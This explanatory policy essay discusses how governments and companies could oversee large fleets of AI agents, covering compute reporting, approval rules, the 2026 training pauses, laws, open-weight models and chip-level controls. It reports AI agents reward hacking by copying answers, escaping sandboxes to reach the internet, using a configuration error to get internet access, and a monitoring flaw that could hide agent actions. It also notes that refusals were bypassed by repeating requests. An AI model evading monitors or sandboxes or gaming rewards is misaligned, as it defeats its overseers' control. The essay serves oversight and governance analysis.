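Anthropic expects that companies of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also warns of surveillance by authoritarian governments and manipulation campaigns tailored to individuals. A company with 100,000 human employees has many people who could object or talk to a journalist. At present, agents are much less likely to do so. During the attack on Hugging Face, a few agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

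There are good reasons to doubt that a company could do this soon. Current agents cannot replace an army, and they depend on data centres that a government can disconnect. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's point that even highly capable AI could not bring elections forward. Competing companies with similar models could help expose or resist an attempt.

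These replies are convincing for 2026, but Davidson and colleagues worry about much more capable systems. The replies also do less to rule out smaller abuses that would not require superhuman AI, such as an executive using a private fleet to spy on critics or influence a regulator. The same records and approvals would help prevent these abuses.

### Reporting and capping research compute

A government could require AI companies to report how they divide their compute between customers, training, internal agents and safety. Outsiders now have to estimate this. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute goes to inference, and Epoch AI puts the share for 2025 at about half. The difference between the two, applied to the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, is enough compute to run about a million agents. Neither estimate separates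 customers' use from OpenAI's own.

The categories would be hard to define because developers also run agents during training. An agent that practises programming to help improve the model uses inference, but the company might report it as training. The report should therefore give the total inference compute used by all agents that aren't working for customers, whatever their purpose. It should also give the largest number of these agents that ran at once.

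A regulator could then cap the compute that a company devotes to automated research. A percentage cap would have to be very low. At the end of 2025, 1% of OpenAI's chips could run about 174,000 agents at ten per chip, nearly six times as many as Anthropic reported. A cap on the number of chips would be stricter at first, but more efficient software would let the same chips run more agents each year.

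Another option is to require companies to devote a minimum share of their automated research compute to safety. Suppose a company uses 100 units, of which 12 go to safety. To reach 20% without reducing other research, it would have to raise safety compute to 22 units, out of a new total of 110. This would let research continue, but the company could comply by relabelling work. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful to customers, so work on it could be labelled as safety.

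Either kind of cap requires someone to decide which tasks count as AI research. An agent that repairs a billing system does not advance the next model, but one that speeds up the training software does, and both may look like ordinary programming. It therefore makes sense to start with reporting, so that a regulator could see whether companies can apply the categories consistently before basing a limit on them.

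### Approval for large runs

Companies could also require more than one person to approve a very large run. Banks do this with large payments so that a dishonest or careless employee cannot send the money alone. The system that allocates chips could block any run of more than, say, 5,000 agents until a researcher and a member of the security team had both entered their keys. The same rule could apply to any run without the usual safeguards.

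The rule would address both arguments for oversight by making someone outside the research team consider the risks and by stopping one insider from secretly using the company's full capacity. The burden would be small if the rule applied to whole runs, because a company has far fewer runs than agents.

An insider could avoid the rule by starting ten runs of 1,000 agents, so the system would have to add up all the runs that a person or team controls. Both approvers may also work for the same chief executive, which is a more serious weakness. If the aim is to restrain the company's leaders, at least one approver needs to answer to an independent part of the board or to someone outside the company. The approvers also need the power to stop a run after it has started. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff chose not to stop a run when they learned of the agents' message board.

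### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can check a company's claims if they can see its internal systems. METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher try this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and they worked on its devices, which never left the building.

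The two outside reviewers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions. The review covered the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it. Still, the two reviewers found these problems in three weeks, which is good evidence that outside review is worthwhile and a reason to be careful with any company's claim that it monitors every action.

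OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let the company redact sensitive information. They could not disclose the redactions independently, as they could in some earlier evaluations. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this when they published their summary on 22 October.

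Anthropic has said it will go further by embedding evaluators from several organisations and giving them access comparable to its employees'. METR's separate study of Anthropic's research speed raised the same conflict over secrecy. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

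That is a reasonable argument for withholding technical methods, but a much weaker one for withholding the number of agents or the share of compute spent on safety, from which a rival would learn little. AI companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to competitors. One solution would be to give evaluators full access but limit what they can take out of the building, as OpenAI did, while guaranteeing their right to publish certain totals and to report serious dangers to a regulator.

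### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026:

| Company | What it paused | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, announced in August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic, announced in August | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
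| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models | 11 days |

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success, can teach bad habits. According to Axios, OpenAI's investigation of the July attack found that models in some training runs had received rewards after exploiting weaknesses in their environment. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the original, copied the answer and earned a reward.

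OpenAI said it used the two-week pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the largest run waited longer while the company did smaller training runs and looked for more evidence of alignment. OpenAI later reported in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the run on 28 August. Anthropic described its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August.

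OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October and that OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October. Internal inference resumed on the same day as training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

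OpenAI could not stop every agent during this pause, because it used teams of them to test its repairs. These agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it found no easy way for an agent to reach the internet while hiding from the company's monitors. It fixed the flaws and restricted its networks further before resuming.

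The pauses show that a leading company can interrupt its most valuable work when it has a specific problem to fix. They are weaker evidence that companies would stop for long, since eleven days is 3% of a year. OpenAI decided for itself when its systems were safe enough to resume, and the public found out three weeks later.

Competition makes longer pauses harder. According to The Next Web, Anthropic argues that one company stopping alone would mainly change which company leads. This is a fair objection to a year-long pause, but a weak one to a pause of 11 days. Companies would have less reason to fear that a rival was quietly continuing if they agreed in advance on what would trigger a pause and let outside evaluators confirm that the problem was fixed.

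### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has the most specific rules on internal use. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

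As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. The EU AI Act is less clear about internal use. Its introductory text says that the duties on general-purpose models should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could claim this exemption for agents that do its research, but a regulator could answer that those agents are building the company's next product.

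Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

| Rule | Duties on internal use | Limit on inference compute or number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published framework; regular risk summaries to the state | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar framework; faster incident reports | None |
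| EU AI Act | Probably applies, with a disputed exemption for internal processes | None, although its Code of Practice asks developers to consider inference when they assess a model |
| White House accord | Voluntary controls, auditor and board committee | None reported |

California's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out much of what worries Forethought. It covers events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through causes such as an AI system helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing crimes without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. The definition would probably not cover a fleet that gathered private information on politicians on an executive's orders.

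Ansari cites Carey's related criticism that the EU Act leaves private companies to define much of the systemic risk they must manage. For internal fleets, this means the company decides whether its agents are dangerous enough to mention and also holds the evidence.

The US export rule of November 2026 restricts computing power for companies from certain countries and does not cover an American company's own agents. If Anthropic increased its internal fleet from 30,000 agents to 300,000, none of these rules would specifically require it to report the new number.

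## Private hardware, open-weight models and controls built into chips

When people run a downloaded model on their own chips, no provider can check who they are, count their tokens or close their account. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, permanently gives up these controls on release. The model may still refuse harmful requests, but users can often remove the refusals with further training. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and AISI got past this by repeating the request a few times.

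Defenders also benefit from this freedom. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, safeguards on closed models blocked the company's requests for help, so it used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. This account comes from *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese @IT article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

### How far open-weight models lag

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

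AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks and an almost seven-month-old one on simulated corporate networks. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks to test on.

The gap between open-weight and closed models may not have kept narrowing. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July, performed significantly below the newest closed models. But Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's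 Ergo 177 days behind.

Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared them with private tests and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicate, which would turn Epoch AI's estimate of four months into nearly eight. But the post notes that some private testers run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models and exaggerate the gap. Most of this evidence is consistent with a lag of three to eight months. Controls that only model providers can apply therefore delay private use of a given capability by months rather than years.

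### The chips a private fleet needs

Memory determines the smallest machine that can run a model at full speed:

**memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + agents × cache per agent**

Kimi K2.6's 1 trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each, which is a common level of compression. Storing them requires seven H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and servers usually hold eight. An eight-H100 server therefore has 140 gigabytes left, enough for the contexts of about 31 agents at 4.5 gigabytes each. Anyone who buys enough hardware for one fast agent can run about 30.

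| Fleet | Model | Chips needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | Kimi K2.6 | 7 H100s (one server of 8) | Memory for the parameters |
| 1 agent | Kimi K3 | 18 H100s (three servers) | Memory for the parameters |
| 1,000 agents | Kimi K2.6 | About 260 H100s | Memory, with 128,000-token contexts |
| 1,000 agents | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 710 H200s | Artificial Analysis' benchmark |
| 1,000 agents | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 18 GB300s | NVIDIA's result on the same benchmark |

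The Kimi K3 figure assumes 2.8 trillion parameters, the size the investor Tunguz gives. The figures in the last two rows are 1,000 divided by the measured number of agents per chip, and a small system might support fewer agents per chip than the one NVIDIA tuned.

Tencent's reported deal for 15,000 Blackwell chips works out at about $80,000 per chip. At that rate, 18 chips would cost around $1.4 million, which many companies and some criminal groups could afford. Someone who needs only one agent and can accept much slower output could keep most of the model's parameters in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper.

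### Whether heavy inference makes open weights matter less

Ord argues that free parameters are worth less if good performance depends on large amounts of inference, because the user still has to pay for the chips. He argues that stolen parameters are worth less for the same reason. If inference per task grows a hundredfold, it becomes most of the cost of using a model at scale, so a thief saves little by not paying for training.

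This argument is strong for large fleets. If each task took 100 times as much inference, the owner of the 18 GB300s would need 1,800 to do the same amount of work, which would cost around $144 million. An order that large is hard to hide from the chip maker and would attract export authorities' attention.

It is much weaker in the case that worries Ord, where a user has only a few important tasks and can make up for a weaker model with extra inference. That extra inference can be cheap. An attempt of 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hundred attempts with DeepSeek's model would cost $119, although it didn't get as far into the network as the others. These are public prices for hosted models, so a private owner's costs would differ.

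Falling prices also weaken Ord's argument over time. If the price of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, then within two years a hundred times as much inference will cost no more than the original amount does now. Chips could still be hard to get. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so anyone who does not already own chips may have to outbid large companies for them.

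Small models also complicate the argument. In Epoch AI's index, Qwen 3.5 Flash scores 144.9, about the same as Claude Opus 4.1, which was Anthropic's largest model less than seven months earlier. Qwen 3.5 Flash is the hosted version of a downloadable model with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. At half a byte per parameter, the model fits on a single gaming graphics card. The formula for converting chips to agents gives about 330 agents running this model per H100, so three or four chips could run 1,000 if memory allowed.

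Both scores have a margin of error of several points, and small models may do worse on unfamiliar work than on benchmarks. Even so, Ord's argument applies mainly to fleets that need the best available performance on every task. A fleet that sends fraudulent messages can operate with last year's performance and very few chips.

### A licence inside the chip

Ansari cites work by Gomes, who concludes that restricting open-weight models without also governing hardware just moves the risk elsewhere. One way to govern hardware after its sale is to build chips that need a licence to work. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how this could work:

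1. A regulator writes a digital licence that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a fixed amount of work. It signs the licence with a secret key.
2. The chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that nobody can change. It also checks that the licence names this chip and has a higher serial number than the last one, so the owner can't forge a licence, borrow one or use it twice.
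3. A meter in the chip deducts work from the allowance.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new licence.

Some of the technology for building controls into chips already exists. Intel sells processors with functions that customers unlock by buying a licence, and many computers will not start unless their startup software has a valid digital signature.

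James Petrie, a co-author of the paper, has proposed metering chips by counting clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip, because they are easy to track and relatively hard to falsify. But the clock also ticks while the arithmetic units are idle, so counting cycles is much like counting chip-hours. Counting transfers from memory would track inference more closely, but it would not count agents either, because batching lets one transfer serve several of them.

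The size of the allowance determines how quickly a regulator can stop a fleet. If each licence covers 30 days of full use, a harmful fleet could continue for up to 30 days after the regulator decides to stop renewing its licences. Daily licences would reduce the delay to at most a day, but the regulator would have to issue 22,500 a month for 750 chips, and a failure in its system could halt thousands of innocent businesses.

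The penalty also has to be large enough for the size of the pool. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND under which unlicensed chips would run at 1% of normal performance. That would cut a pool of 7,400 agents to 74, but someone with 75,000 chips could still run about 7,400 agents.

A licence of this kind limits the total work a private fleet can do, even when the model is open and the owner ignores the law. But the meter doesn't show whether a fleet is harmful, so the regulator still has to decide who deserves a licence.

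### Location checks and limits on linking chips

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures the delay:

**greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2**

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres away and can't be in China. Measurements from several servers narrow down the position. An owner can delay the responses, but O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could presume a chip is in a forbidden place unless the measurements rule that out. The main danger is that someone copies the chip's secret key to another device, which then responds from the permitted location. Some secure data centres also have no internet connection, so their chips couldn't respond.

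Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system for checking chip locations would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. A location check does not identify who is using the chip, so a data centre in Malaysia would pass even if it rented all its chips to a company in Shanghai. The November 2026 export rule addresses this problem. Location checks therefore restrain private fleets mainly by making smuggling harder.

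Limits on linking chips are aimed at training. In one version, the manufacturer sets a fixed group of chips that can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. A proposal that came out of a US government consultation would have restricted that outside traffic to 1 gigabyte per second. In another version, each chip can connect to only a limited number of others, and a regulator can change the limit.

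The limit would seriously slow conventional training across many groups of chips, but it would barely affect agents that run separately. If 7,400 agents each write 50 tokens per second, they produce about 1.5 megabytes of text per second, less than one six-hundredth of the limit. Inference would be affected only if a group were too small to hold the model. For example, eight H100s can run Kimi K2.6 but not Kimi K3. O'Gara and colleagues present the preservation of smaller-scale training and inference as an advantage of these limits, but it also makes them a poor tool against a fleet of agents.

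### How ready the hardware controls are

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates twenty hardware mechanisms. The ones that bear most directly on private fleets are these:

| Control | Effect on a private fleet | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip meter and enforced licence | Limits total work | Needs research and development |
| Remote shutdown | Stops every agent on the chip | Needs research and development; politically speculative |
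| Location check in software | Shows where the chip is, not who uses it | Near-term |
| Limit on links, built into the chip | Very little | Speculative |
| Physical inspection | Counts the chips at known sites | Deployable now |

The most useful controls for inference are therefore among the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that enough of the chips would come into use four years after that. If work had started in April 2026, the controls would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. China is also trying to build its own advanced chips, and if it succeeded, the United States and its allies would have less power to require such features.

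**Security.** The owner of a licensed chip has a motive to attack it and can do so in private. Ansari expects ordinary companies to look for software flaws, and better-funded groups to disturb the chip's voltage or read secrets from its power use. A state could edit the circuits of individual chips, but could hardly do this to thousands. Ansari therefore thinks the aim should be for tampering to leave traces an inspector can find, as in nuclear inspections. The licensing system would also be a target, because anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could authorise unlimited use.

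**Abuse.** A government that can switch off chips abroad can use that power in an unrelated dispute, and a corrupt one could use it against critics at home. Ansari expects many importing countries to refuse chips under such control. Petrie and colleagues have proposed that certain actions require approval from most or all of a group of governments. That would reduce the danger, but nobody has worked out a detailed design, and a slow vote is unsuitable for stopping an attack in progress.

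**Chips already sold.** The roughly 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 have no such licence. They could run about 170 million agents at 50 agents per chip, the rate implied by Epoch AI's figures for medium-length contexts. For this reason, O'Gara and colleagues consider controls that can be added to existing chips especially valuable. A software update could add location checks to some of them, but an owner who wants to hide chips would have little reason to install it. These chips will wear out and fall behind newer ones, but better software may let them run more agents in the meantime.

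### The US chip-tracking bills

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which still had to pass but has done so every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

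Commerce could choose among location signals, inspections and other methods, and would have up to a year to impose the requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the March text mentions only "periodic" inspections. If owners can predict a visit, they can move chips beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sensible, and Commerce could meet it by ordering inspections at short notice.

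The American chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said that NVIDIA's staff had privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that NVIDIA never put this in writing and did not respond to a request for comment. NVIDIA's later actions support Foster's account. At the end of November, the company announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations.

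None of this would limit how much inference a chip performs. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the bill's supporters at CAIS Action Fund, quotes an earlier version of the bill that ruled out reading it as requiring a kill switch, or a mechanism that disables a chip in the wrong place. The bill could keep chips away from forbidden owners, but a permitted owner could run as many agents as the chips allow.

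The AI Overwatch Act, also attached to the defence bill, includes provisions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward people who report chip smuggling, passed the Senate in May, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). Informants could help detect private fleets, since the staff who install the chips may be the only outsiders who know the fleets exist.

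### Agreements between states

A treaty could limit inference by states that run their own models on their own chips, where no commercial provider can supervise them. Suppose two states each agree to use no more than 100,000 H100s, or equivalent chips, to run agents. Each would declare its data centres, the serial numbers of its chips and the purpose of each group of chips. Inspectors would compare the serial numbers with chip makers' sales records, visit the data centres at short notice and count the chips. They could then check power readings, attested meters or samples of the recorded work.

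Counting chips is the most practical part. Fewer than two dozen factories could make the relevant chips in 2023, so a register could begin there. Some proposals would go further and build enforcement into the chips. Ansari describes a "Global Compute Pause Button" by Ramiah and colleagues that combines a chip register, offline licences and a cap on the number of operations.

Two published proposals would require monitoring of even small clusters. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggested a threshold of eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both work, would set it at the equivalent of 16 H100s. Both proposals aim to prevent the training of superhuman AI, but thresholds this low would also cover many agent fleets. Sixteen H100s could run about 60 long-context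 agents with Kimi K2.6, or up to 5,300 with the small Qwen model.

The 18 GB300s that could run 1,000 agents count as roughly 68 H100s by the US export measure, more than four times the Institute's threshold. An owner could stay below the threshold by splitting them across five or more unconnected sites, with some loss of efficiency. Training a leading model that way would be far harder, although Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

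A fleet is also physically harder to find than a training cluster. O'Gara and colleagues put the clusters that train leading models at more than 100,000 H100s, whose chips alone draw about 70 megawatts. Eighteen GB300s in a rack draw roughly 35 kilowatts, too little to stand out in satellite images or a city's electricity use. A hacking fleet may also finish within hours, while a large training run lasts weeks or months.

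Even when inspectors find the right building, inference is harder to check than training. A developer can save copies of a model at intervals during training, and an inspector can rerun parts of the training to check that they lead from one copy to the next. Inference consists of billions of separate requests, many of which contain private or military information that a state would refuse to show. Inspectors also cannot treat all inference as suspicious, because hospitals and software companies use it every day.

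A state can also switch permitted chips to another use quickly. If one of the two states declares another 400,000 H100s for scientific work, it could load a language model onto them and run 4 million more agents, at ten per chip, without moving any hardware. An annual inspection would miss this, so monitoring would have to be continuous. A limit on the total number of chips would be easier to verify and would cover every use, but it would also leave the states with less computing power for science and medicine.
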